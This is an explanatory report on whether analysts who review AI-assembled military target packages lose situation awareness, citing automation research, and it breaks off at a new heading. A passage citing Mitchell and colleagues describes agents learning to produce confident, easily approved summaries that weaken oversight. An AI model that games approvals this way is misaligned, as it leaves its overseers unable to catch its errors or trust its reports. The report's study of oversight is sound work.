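# Loss of situation awareness when targeting analysts review AI-assembled packages instead of building them

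## What targeting analysts do, and what changes when an AI agent assembles the package

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and how. Before an aircraft or missile unit receives its orders, staff officers and intelligence analysts normally compile a target package. This file covers what the proposed target is, where it is, what it does for the enemy, what the evidence is, how many civilians an attack would probably harm and which weapon would suit. Target development is the analytic work of finding, identifying and documenting a target before anyone approves a strike.

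In 2026 the US military announced AI agents for part of this work. An AI agent is software that runs on a language model and carries out several steps by itself, such as querying databases and drafting a package. When an agent assembles the package, the analyst reads it instead of building it. Research on pilots and plant operators gives some reason to worry about this change, because people who supervise an automated task tend to know less about its state than people who perform it, notice failures later and lose skill. It is less clear that the same holds in a targeting cell, where the analyst checks a document after the agent has finished.

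### How people build a package

US forces take their targeting procedure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual of joint targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), and their more detailed instruction, *Target Development Standards* (2016). Both specify what each step must produce. Any account of what analysts learn by doing the steps is an inference from the nature of the work, though a modest one.

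In a hypothetical case, analysts suspect that an enemy rocket unit repairs its launchers in the west wing of a long warehouse beside a rail siding in a river town. Nobody on the targeting staff knows yet that the east wing houses a bakery with a night shift.

The work starts before anyone picks out a building, when the commander sets an objective such as stopping the rocket fire. Intelligence analysts and targeteers (the military's word for targeting specialists) then study the enemy's rocket force as a system of launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links and roads. They rate each part by how much the system depends on it and how well the enemy could absorb its loss. An analyst who has done this knows why the warehouse matters and what would make it stop mattering, such as a second workshop that could take over the repairs within days.

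**Nomination.** An analyst enters the warehouse as a potential target and opens an electronic folder for it. At this basic stage the analyst has to establish that the warehouse is a single, distinguishable thing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staff to start with the records already in the national database and to ask how current and complete they are. The analyst finds two records for the warehouse. One is six years old and lists the site as grain storage. The other is newer, comes from another command, lists the site as vehicle maintenance, and draws its outline around both wings. The Joint Chiefs have staff take overlapping outlines and duplicate records to the organisations that own the entries. An analyst who has done this knows that the building's function was in dispute and why somebody changed the listing.

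**Identification and location.** To find out what the building does now, the analyst consults specialists in the intelligence agencies and requests new collection if nobody knows. If an intercepted message mentions repairs but an informant reports that the unit moved out in spring, the analyst weighs the two reports and will probably remember the one they rejected. Location is a separate job. For a precision weapon, a certified analyst measures the aimpoint in three dimensions. An analyst who studies the roofline to place that point also sees that the two wings have separate doors and that delivery vans park at the eastern one.

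The sharpest satellite picture of the repair shop shows launchers in the yard, but it is eleven months old. A hazy one from three weeks ago shows the yard empty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that information about a target's location goes out of date faster when the enemy can more easily move the target's function elsewhere, and a repair shop is easier to move than a refinery.

Outside agencies may now vet the folder. These include the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. According to the same article, the folder needs at least minimal entries on collateral damage, and on the intelligence that a strike would gain or lose, before vetting begins. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional. Commanders are to reserve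 it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible dual use, because vetting everything would strain the agencies, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander. The warehouse, with its two conflicting records, ought to qualify, but somebody has to notice the conflict before they can request vetting because of it.

**Validation.** A board or similar body checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, then adds it to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it. The board's members learn about the warehouse from the folder.

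**Estimating civilian harm.** Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage from each weapon under consideration. For example, an estimator who asks about the delivery vans at a site may learn that they serve a bakery whose night shift makes three in the morning one of the worst times to strike, though it had looked like the safest. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president.

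**Approval.** Targeteers condense the long folder into a brief, planners work the target into a prioritised list, and the joint force commander approves, amends or rejects the list. Military lawyers review the selection of targets and should be on hand throughout. If it becomes apparent before the attack that the warehouse is no longer a lawful target, the commander must cancel or suspend the strike. For targets that turn up during the current day's operations, staff apply the same general standards quickly and may record less detail.

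### The same warehouse, assembled by an agent

Suppose instead that an agent is told to find the rocket unit's repair sites and draft a package for each. A few minutes later, a reviewer opens the package on the warehouse. It has an identifier, coordinates, a function ("launcher repair"), three supporting sources, a sharp picture with launchers in the yard, a low casualty estimate and a recommended weapon. Each sentence may have a genuine source. The table sets out what could lie behind such a page.

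| | What happened during assembly | What the reviewer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discarded sources | The agent ranked the informant's report low and dropped it | Three sources, all pointing to launcher repair |
| Conflicts between databases | The agent found "grain storage" and "vehicle maintenance" and kept the newer record | One function, without qualification |
| Age of imagery | The agent preferred the sharp picture to the recent one | A clear image, with the date in small type or missing |
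| Civilian presence | No database that the agent can query lists the bakery | A low estimate |
| Alternatives never generated | The agent never tested whether a haulage firm now uses the yard, or whether a parts depot across the river would be a better target | One explanation and one target |

Human analysts also drop sources and trust sharp pictures too readily, and their finished packages leave out most of what they rejected. An agent may well search more records than a tired analyst would, and catch a duplicate that a person would miss. Designers could also make the agent display conflicts and keep a log, which a patient reviewer could use to recover the informant's report and the hazy picture. But the log would not include an alternative explanation that the agent never considered, and a reviewer could supply one only from knowledge that the package does not contain.

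### What the US military has announced and shown

Public information on real systems is limited, and much of it comes from the people who build or buy them. The closest match to the invented case is Agent Network, which the Department of War announced in June 2026 in the press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department also said that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

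In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the programme conceded that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. Illia Pashkov, founder of the company SINT Labs, told the outlet that some systems compress weeks of analyst work into an afternoon. He said the danger is a confident agent that runs without a logbook or a person responsible for the decision. It is unclear from the press release and the article whether an analyst works through an option before the commander sees it, which is the detail that matters most for situation awareness.

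Palantir, one of the main contractors, also builds Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship decision-support system. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven merges drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents into one map. It can also rank the available weapons for a chosen target, and its Agent Studio gives users assistants that run on language models. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems.

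Agents are also spreading outside the large programmes. *Agent Network*, an article from the Potomac Officers Club, which promotes defence-industry events, relays an unnamed Pentagon source's claim that staff built more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents in five weeks, for jobs from image analysis to drafting reports. The figure does not show how many of those agents are involved in targeting.

The case for having an AI agent assemble the package is that gathering data takes up most of analysts' time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and about 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are probably rhetorical, since he cited no time study. Even if they are accurate, some of that gathering is useful. Copying coordinates from one terminal to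 another teaches an analyst almost nothing, and losing that task does no harm. But gathering data is also how the analyst discovered that two databases disagreed about the warehouse. An analyst whose tool does the gathering loses that chance to discover disagreements, unless the tool's designers make it display them.

In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged commanders to automate the steps of targeting where possible, but cautioned in the same appendix against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". Their example was weather data. When it passes directly between machines, the person who receives it may not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster ever looked at it, and so may make a risky decision based on expired information. An analyst relying on the eleven-month-old picture of the warehouse runs the same risk, with higher stakes.

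### Builders, reviewers and approvers

Commanders have always approved packages that they did not build, so AI agents will not introduce this practice. Commanders read a brief of the folder, lawyers review a selection that other people made, and the validation board meets once the folder is largely full. In this report, a builder does the target development. A package reviewer is anyone who checks or approves a package without having built it, and an approver is a reviewer with the authority to approve the package.

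Until now, reviewers and approvers could rely on the analyst who had built the package. A lawyer who wondered about the vans in the picture could call the analyst, who would remember the separate doors and might admit to never having found out what was behind the eastern one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want the units that fly the mission, further down the chain, to receive the reasoning behind a target and have a channel to the targeteers. When an AI agent assembles the package, there may be nobody in the chain who built it, and the lawyer's question then goes to an analyst who has only read the same page as the lawyer.

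Under the 2016 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, formal responsibility "always rests with the targeteer developing the target", and using an AI agent does not by itself change that. If an agent develops the target, the person who holds that responsibility may be one more reviewer.

An agent has the advantage of answering the reviewer's questions at once and at any hour, and with a good log the reviewer could check the answers. But the reviewer must first think of the questions. An analyst who had built the package and was uneasy about the informant's report would have mentioned it without being asked.

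### Awareness, and two ways of standing outside a task

The analyst who builds a package has what psychologists call situation awareness, which a reviewer may lack. It means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding its significance and anticipating what will happen next. At the warehouse, an analyst with situation awareness would see the vans, realise that civilians work in the east wing, and foresee that a night strike would catch them there. People are "out of the loop" when they supervise an automated task without performing it and are therefore less ready to detect or correct its failures.

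Official assurances mostly concern who decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision-support systems, opens with Admiral Brad Cooper's March 2026 statement that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That statement can be true of a commander who knows nothing about the bakery. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

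Those shortages need different remedies, but discussions of "human control" tend to treat them as one problem. One reviewer of the warehouse package may not know that there is a bakery. Another may have noticed the vans but defer to the system's low estimate because the system has been right all month. A third, who has not read imagery for two years, may be unable to tell a covered launcher from a lorry in the hazy picture. Showing more sources would help the first reviewer but do little for the third, who has lost the skill to read them.

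Most of the older research studied people monitoring a process as it runs, such as pilots on autopilot, whereas a package reviewer starts after the process has ended. A pilot who watches the instruments can see a failure as it happens and may still have time to take over. The reviewer sees only the finished package, where an error made early in assembly is harder to notice because it looks just like the correct material around it. But when the tempo of operations allows, the reviewer can reopen a source, order a new picture or send the package back, which a pilot close to the ground has no equivalent way to do. Findings from the cockpit could therefore understate or overstate the problem for targeting staff.

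## Theories of why people lose track of work they only monitor

Most theory on this subject starts from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants. Bainbridge asked what work remains for a human operator when a computer runs the plant in normal conditions and the operator has to step in when something goes wrong. By an irony she meant an outcome directly opposite to what people would expect. Her central example is that a more advanced control system may depend more on its operator.

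### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working.

Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one and struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong and the operator needs more skill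 than usual.

People's knowledge of the work also fades when they only monitor it, because they recall most easily what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A targeting cell could face the same problem, because the first people to review AI-assembled packages will have built packages for years, but those who join later may never build one.

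The operator also needs a picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge described it as a store of predictions and decisions, not raw readings, and it takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once when the automatic system fails has only minimal information. The analyst working on the warehouse similarly needs to remember the informant's report and why it seemed weak.

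Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Managers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it decides well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator cannot follow the calculations at the computer's speed and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Her argument is stronger for a claim that the agent has found the best target among thousands of candidates than for parts of a target package such as the date of a picture, which a reviewer with an hour to spare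 can check without repeating everything the agent did.

Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She suspected that operators may learn little from even a well-designed display if it needs no thought, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it. Analysts may likewise learn little from a well-written package. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

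Bainbridge ran no experiments to test these arguments. She based some on other people's studies and others on observations, such as one of a plant where operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She also wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which counts in reviewers' favour.

### Situation awareness and how people lose it

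Mica Endsley, an American industrial engineer, published a general model of situation awareness in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving (level 1), understanding (level 2) and anticipating (level 3). Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, applied the model to combat for the US Air Force. In their example, a pilot sees several enemy fighters, recognises the formation and foresees how it is likely to attack. A novice might see the same aircraft but reach only level 1.

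Attention and working memory are limited, so experts rely on mental models, which are learned patterns of how situations usually go. They use these models to decide where to look and to fill gaps with typical values. The models also create expectations, and Endsley and Jones noted that people process information faster when it fits what they expect and make more mistakes when it does not. A reviewer who opens a package headed "launcher repair" already expects a launcher, and may take a covered lorry for a covered launcher. The analyst who opened the original folder found two conflicting records and no heading to create that expectation.

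In a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, divided the out-of-the-loop problem into loss of skill and loss of situation awareness. She gave three causes for the loss of awareness:

- **Vigilance and complacency.** People's attention lapses, or they check too seldom because the system has worked well so far.
- **Passive processing.** People who decide where to look and how to weigh what they find tend to understand more than people who receive the result.
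- **Changed feedback.** Automation may remove cues that came with doing the job. When an analyst searches for recent reports on the repair shop and finds none, the empty result is itself a warning. If an agent runs the search, the reviewer may never learn that it came back empty.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system (advisory software), then made the system fail. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, and the researchers judged passive processing to be the most likely cause of the lost awareness. If that also holds for targeting, telling reviewers to stay alert will not be enough, because an attentive reader of a package could still understand less than an analyst who had built it.

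Some information never reaches the reader. In *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the 1995 conference proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, Charles Billings of Ohio State University used a distinction from his colleague Richard Pew to separate three levels of awareness: what people actually have, the best they could attain from the available information, and an ideal match to reality. If people fall short of what they could attain, the display or their training is at fault. If even the attainable level is too low, they lack information, often because a designer never thought they would need it. A reviewer who overlooks the delivery vans in the warehouse picture has a display or training problem, but one whose agent cropped the vans out of the picture lacks information.

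### Stages of automation and the lumberjack effect

How much awareness people lose may depend on which part of the job the machine does. In 2000, the automation researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can do a little or a lot at each stage. An agent is acquiring information when it collects records and pictures of the warehouse, analysing it when it reconciles the two records and writes "launcher repair", and helping to select a decision when it recommends a target and a weapon. The Department of War's assurance that commanders stay in charge of every decision concerns selection and execution, so it is compatible with full automation of acquisition and analysis.

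The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that as a machine does more at each stage of a task, or takes on later stages, routine performance improves and workload drops, but performance gets worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The sharpest change should come when the machine goes from analysing information to recommending a choice, because the person can then do the job without forming a view of the situation. Experimental tests have given mixed results.

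Even if the hypothesis is true, more automation may still be worth having. An agent that rarely fails could prevent more errors than its reviewers miss, depending on how often it fails and how serious each failure is.

### Unaware, deferring or deskilled

Signal detection theory, a standard way of describing yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, helps to separate the three ways a reviewer can fail. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 packages, of which 100 are sound and 100 have a serious flaw. Objecting to a flawed package is a hit, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. The reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each package. These levels of suspicion form one bell curve for sound packages and another, with a higher average, for flawed ones. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion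 passes a threshold.

In this example, a competent reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold halfway between the averages. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the theory.

| Reviewer | What changes | Hits among 100 flawed packages | False alarms among 100 sound packages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | Nothing | 84 | 16 |
| Unaware | Half of the flaws leave no trace in the package | 50 | 16 |
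| Deferring | The threshold rises by one standard deviation | 50 | 2 |
| Deskilled | Sensitivity falls from 2 to 1, with the threshold still halfway | 69 | 31 |

The unaware reviewer catches 42 of the 50 visible flaws. The other 50 flawed packages look sound, so the reviewer objects to them only as often as to sound ones, which adds 8 hits by chance. The deferring reviewer also scores 50 hits, so a supervisor who counted only hits could not tell the two apart. The supervisor could distinguish them by counting false alarms, because the deferring reviewer objects to almost nothing and so raises few.

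Lack of skill can be harder to distinguish from lack of information. A deskilled reviewer who kept their earlier threshold would have 50 hits and 16 false alarms, the same as the unaware reviewer. One way to tell them apart is to give both reviewers the missing sources, which should help the unaware reviewer much more.

Serious flaws presumably affect far fewer than half of packages. If one package in 50 is flawed, and flawed packages look on average two standard deviations more suspicious than sound ones, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the threshold for objecting almost three standard deviations above the average for sound packages. Even a fully competent reviewer would then catch only about 17 percent of the flawed ones. That policy makes sense if missing a flaw is no worse than objecting needlessly. If missing a flaw is 49 times as bad, the best threshold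 is halfway between the averages for sound and flawed packages, and the reviewer should catch 84 percent. Judging whether a reviewer is complacent therefore requires deciding how many needless delays are acceptable to prevent one mistaken strike.

### Whether the terms explain anything

Some researchers doubt that "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" explain errors. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of complacency research, opens with the definition used by ASRS, an aviation reporting system: "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that the system is fine. If an investigator says a pilot missed a failure because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the failure, the explanation is circular.

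Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that concepts such as situation awareness replace one label with another instead of breaking it into things researchers can measure. They also argued that no evidence could refute these concepts and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed studying characteristics of performance instead of inferred states of mind. Billings had similarly warned in 1995 against using awareness to explain human error, because the reasoning is circular. He thought researchers could still measure how people acquire awareness and what they end up knowing.

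Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation by pointing to the many experiments that measure them. For example, an experimenter can stop a simulation, blank the screens and ask pilots where the other aircraft are. The experimenter can score the answers whether or not anyone has made a mistake yet, so experiments can disprove a theory that links those answers to later performance.

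This reply works well for situation awareness, because researchers can compare people's answers with the facts. It works for complacency only if researchers first settle how often a person ought to check. The objection still applies after an accident, when the error may be the only evidence of what someone knew. For the same reason, saying that a reviewer lost situation awareness explains little after a mistaken strike, but a researcher could ask reviewers beforehand which sources the agent dropped and compare their answers with the log.

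Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later broadened their criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that designers treat variation in how people work as a fault, although it fills the gap between work as planners imagine it and work as people do it. They described anaesthetic teams who did an elaborate set-up before each operation so that their monitors could show rapid changes in blood pressure. In targeting, the lawyer's call to the analyst about the vans fills a similar gap.

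A different reply to Dekker accepts that blaming individuals is a mistake but keeps the concept of situation awareness. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) argues that systems, not people, lose it, whereas Endsley and Jones had held that it exists only in a person's mind. If the informant's report is in the agent's log and nobody has read it, then for Endsley and Jones nobody is aware of the report, while on the systems view the fault lies in the link between the log and the people who need the report. Both views predict the same bad decision, but the systems view makes it harder to stop at blaming the reviewer.

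### Two arguments from 2026

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extended Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They hold that somebody has to supervise an agent while it works, because people cannot reliably catch its errors by reviewing its output and nobody can test every possible sequence of steps in advance. But they argue that this supervision makes people worse at supervising. The supervisor faces a fast stream of plans, tool calls and drafts, with repeated requests for permission, and begins to approve without reading closely. The supervisor also gets less practice in weighing evidence.

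They also described a possible feedback loop. If developers train the agent to treat approval as success, hasty approvals count as much as careful ones. The agent may then learn to produce confident, simple summaries that are easy to approve, even if nobody intends this. It is unclear whether the makers of targeting systems use approvals in training or tuning.

Mitchell and colleagues also answered several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They replied that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That distinction is less clear for target packages, because the reviewer evaluates a document that may also recommend an attack. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agreed that better tools are necessary, but added that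 readers need attention and judgment to use an explanation, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. A third is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. They answered that users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output, so training on users' preferences could reward output that weakens oversight.

Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from coding, essay writing and users' own reports. The paper makes the decline of overseers plausible but does not show how quickly it happens or whether it affects intelligence analysts.

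Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, is more concerned with what the reviewer never sees. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the alternatives, and the commander can only approve or reject the one target that remains. Training commanders to be sceptical will not bring the alternatives back. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when systems must show competing hypotheses, other targets or their own uncertainty.

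The trap can exist even when every line of a package is correct. The warehouse might be a lawful target and the casualty estimate accurate, but the parts depot across the river would have been a better choice. Human staffs also filter options, and Talbert accepts that this kind of failure is not new. However, a commander can ask a staff officer about the depot.

Analysts can sometimes recover an option that an AI system never presented. In a training exercise that Talbert described, an AI system gave low priority to a hotel camera feed and missed a person leaving by a side exit. After another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised an uneven walk. The analyst had an independent clue, access to the raw video and the skill to read it, but a package reviewer may have none of these.

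### Where targeting differs from flying

Bainbridge proposed alarms to compensate for poor vigilance. A plant alarm can compare a pressure with a fixed limit, but no similar limit exists for detecting a wrong statement about what a building is used for. Software could flag an old picture or two conflicting records, but it could not detect that a building is a bakery if none of its data showed this.

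Feedback is also slower in targeting than in flying. A pilot who enters the wrong course may see the aircraft turn within seconds, but news of a targeting mistake may come months later from a survivor or a journalist, or never. A picture taken after the strike shows a ruined building whether or not anyone repaired launchers there. A reviewer could therefore approve bad packages for a month and conclude that the system is always right. Analysts who build packages themselves also get poor feedback, so some of the skill reviewers stand to lose may never have been very good.

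Fatigue from repeated approvals probably fits a reviewer's work better than the half-hour limit on vigilance. That limit does not apply directly because it comes from long watches in which almost nothing happens, whereas a reviewer has a document to read and must respond each time. Passive processing and missing information seem likely to matter more here than in a cockpit, because the reviewer takes no part in assembling the package and sees only what the agent kept.

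### Four predictions for package reviewers

Taken together, the theories lead to four predictions about people who review packages instead of building them.

1. **Reviewers will know less than builders about what was left out.** This requires that the package hides discarded sources and conflicts, and that reviewers do not reopen the sources themselves. It also requires that builders would have looked properly. An analyst who copies an old record into the folder without reading it has no advantage.

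2. **Reviewers will miss more of the errors in a package, especially rare kinds.** This requires that building the package would have exposed the error and that nothing else draws attention to it. The effect should be stronger when reviewers are short of time or have seen a long run of good packages. The total number of errors could still fall if the agent makes far fewer than a human builder.

3. **Reviewers' unaided skill will fall.** This requires a long enough period without practice, and no exercises or other duties that keep the skill in use. It can happen even if the agent never makes a mistake. Recruits who start as reviewers have little skill to lose, and for them the prediction is that they will not acquire it.

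4. **The harm will grow as machines move from gathering information to recommending targets.** Here harm means worse judgment in the cases where the agent is wrong, so the agent has to be wrong sometimes. The prediction also requires that reviewers stop forming their own view once they have a recommendation. If they must write down a judgment before they see the agent's, the effect should shrink.

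## Experiments on monitoring automation, from student volunteers to nuclear operators

Controlled experiments bear on three of the four predictions: that people who monitor a task know less about it than people who do it, that they miss more errors, and that the harm grows as the machine does more. None of the experiments described here ran long enough to test the fourth, the loss of unaided skill. Most used students and simplified tasks. A few used professionals, and researchers have argued since 2018 over whether the students' results apply to them.

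### A route adviser that failed

Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment is the early study closest to a reviewer's job, because it automated a decision rather than a control movement. Students solved route-choice problems with varying levels of help from an expert system. Some had no help, some received a recommendation and chose for themselves, some had to approve the system's choice, some could only veto it, and those in the fully automated condition only watched. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to choose unaided.

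People made decisions more slowly after the failure, especially those who had only watched the system. Those at intermediate levels of automation slowed less. Situation awareness followed the same pattern. People who had only watched took in the facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they understood their meaning less well (level 2 awareness).

This supports the first prediction and, less directly, the fourth. The students weren't missing information, but the reviewer of the warehouse package never sees the informant's report and so could lose perception as well as understanding. The experiment doesn't test the second prediction, because nobody had to notice that the expert system had failed.

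### Measuring what somebody knows

Researchers usually measure situation awareness with a freeze probe, in which they blank the screens mid-task and ask the participant questions. Kaber (2000), in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, described a version for airline pilots. It draws from a pool of about 45 questions: 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on what will happen next.

Freezing a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work, so some researchers ask them while the task runs and leave the displays visible. The two methods reflect a disagreement about what awareness is. Freeze probes test what people can report from memory, while questions asked during the task also count knowing where to look as awareness. A reviewer who can't recall the date of the warehouse picture but could find it in five seconds would fail the freeze probe and pass the other test. Which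 result matters depends on whether the reviewer would think to look.

Experimenters also use self-ratings, which measure how aware people feel. Some count errors as signs of low awareness, but this repeats the circular reasoning that critics of the concept objected to.

Researchers also disagree about how well awareness scores predict performance. In 2024 de Winter and Eisma argued that human factors research relies on invalid concepts, citing work by Bakdash and colleagues that found only weak correlations between awareness scores and performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a reply in defence of the field, accused de Winter and Eisma of cherry-picking and disputed the Bakdash work. Endsley has pointed to two studies in which awareness correlated with how quickly people took over after an automation problem. It seems safest to measure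 awareness and performance separately rather than infer one from the other.

A freeze probe would be easy to run on a package reviewer, because the experimenter could close the file without interrupting control of an aircraft or reactor.

### Missing the failures of a steady machine

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on missed automation failures in 1993. Volunteers who were not pilots did three jobs at once in a simplified flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel supply themselves, while supervising an automated system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system occasionally missed a malfunction, which the volunteer was supposed to catch. It caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some volunteers, but alternated between high and low reliability for others.

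Volunteers with the variable system detected about 82 percent of its failures, compared with about 33 percent for those with the constant system. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When monitoring the engine was their only task, people detected nearly all the failures with either system.

The second prediction therefore holds here when people have other things to do. A low detection rate doesn't by itself prove complacency, because participants may have sensibly put the tracking task first. But both groups had the same competing tasks, so priorities alone can't easily explain the difference between them.

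Driving research has found similar results. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, reports that drivers using automation are less aware than manual drivers when they turn to other tasks. A reviewer with an hour to spend on one package is roughly in the single-task condition, but someone who has thirty packages to review and phone calls to answer is closer to the volunteers who missed two-thirds of the failures.

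### Ten ways to divide a task

More automation does not always reduce awareness. Kaber and Endsley described one experiment in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) and later published it in full as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for any that reached the centre, and there were always too many to eliminate.

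The job had four parts: monitoring the screen, generating strategies, selecting one and implementing it. The researchers divided these between student and computer in ten ways, from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed back control three times for a minute each. In the other two, the simulation froze three times so the student could answer questions.

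Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans themselves and the computer helped carry them out. After a failure, they recovered worst at the two levels of automation that let them queue boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley suggested that these students had been thinking about future boxes and lost track of the present ones.

On the freeze questions, by contrast, students showed a better understanding of the situation when the computer did or shared the selecting, including under full automation. The researchers attributed this to students having more time to look at the screen when their load was lighter. At one level of automation, labeled "automated decision making", students understood more than those working by hand but were among the worst at recovering from a failure.

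This counts against the simple form of the first and fourth predictions. An analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates between terminals might spend the time examining the delivery vans more closely. It also means a reviewer could score well on questions about a package and still cope badly when the agent stops working.

### Eighteen experiments together

Because single studies disagreed, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments in 2014 to test the lumberjack effect. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so for each experiment the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

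| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four correlations have the sign the lumberjack effect predicts, and the evidence that automation helps routine performance is strong. The evidence of harm is weaker than the researchers suggest when they say the results "fairly conclusively" confirm the hypothesis. They used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction, and the p-values were 0.03 for performance after a breakdown and 0.05 for awareness. A two-tailed test would double both, and neither would then reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlations also don't show how large the harm is, because a condition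 with slightly worse results counts the same as one with disastrous results if both differences are statistically significant.

The meta-analysis is also the main evidence that harm rises most when a machine goes from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. Six experiments compared conditions on both sides of that line, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, which is nearly as strong as a correlation can be. But the table of individual results gives a value for performance after a breakdown in only two of the six, both run by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, two of whom also wrote the meta-analysis. The correlation therefore rests on two experiments by one group, though the fourth prediction may well be right about where harm rises most.

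The result is also hard to apply to targeting because the researchers defined a breakdown as a complete one, after which people had to do the task by hand. The equivalent in a targeting cell would be the agent going offline and analysts having to build packages again. A plausible package with a wrong line in it is a partial failure, so the −0.34 doesn't apply to a reviewer with a flawed package. The −0.29 mixes answers to questions with mistakes, because the meta-analysis counted following wrong advice or missing a problem the machine had not flagged as evidence of poor awareness.

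### Airline pilots at work

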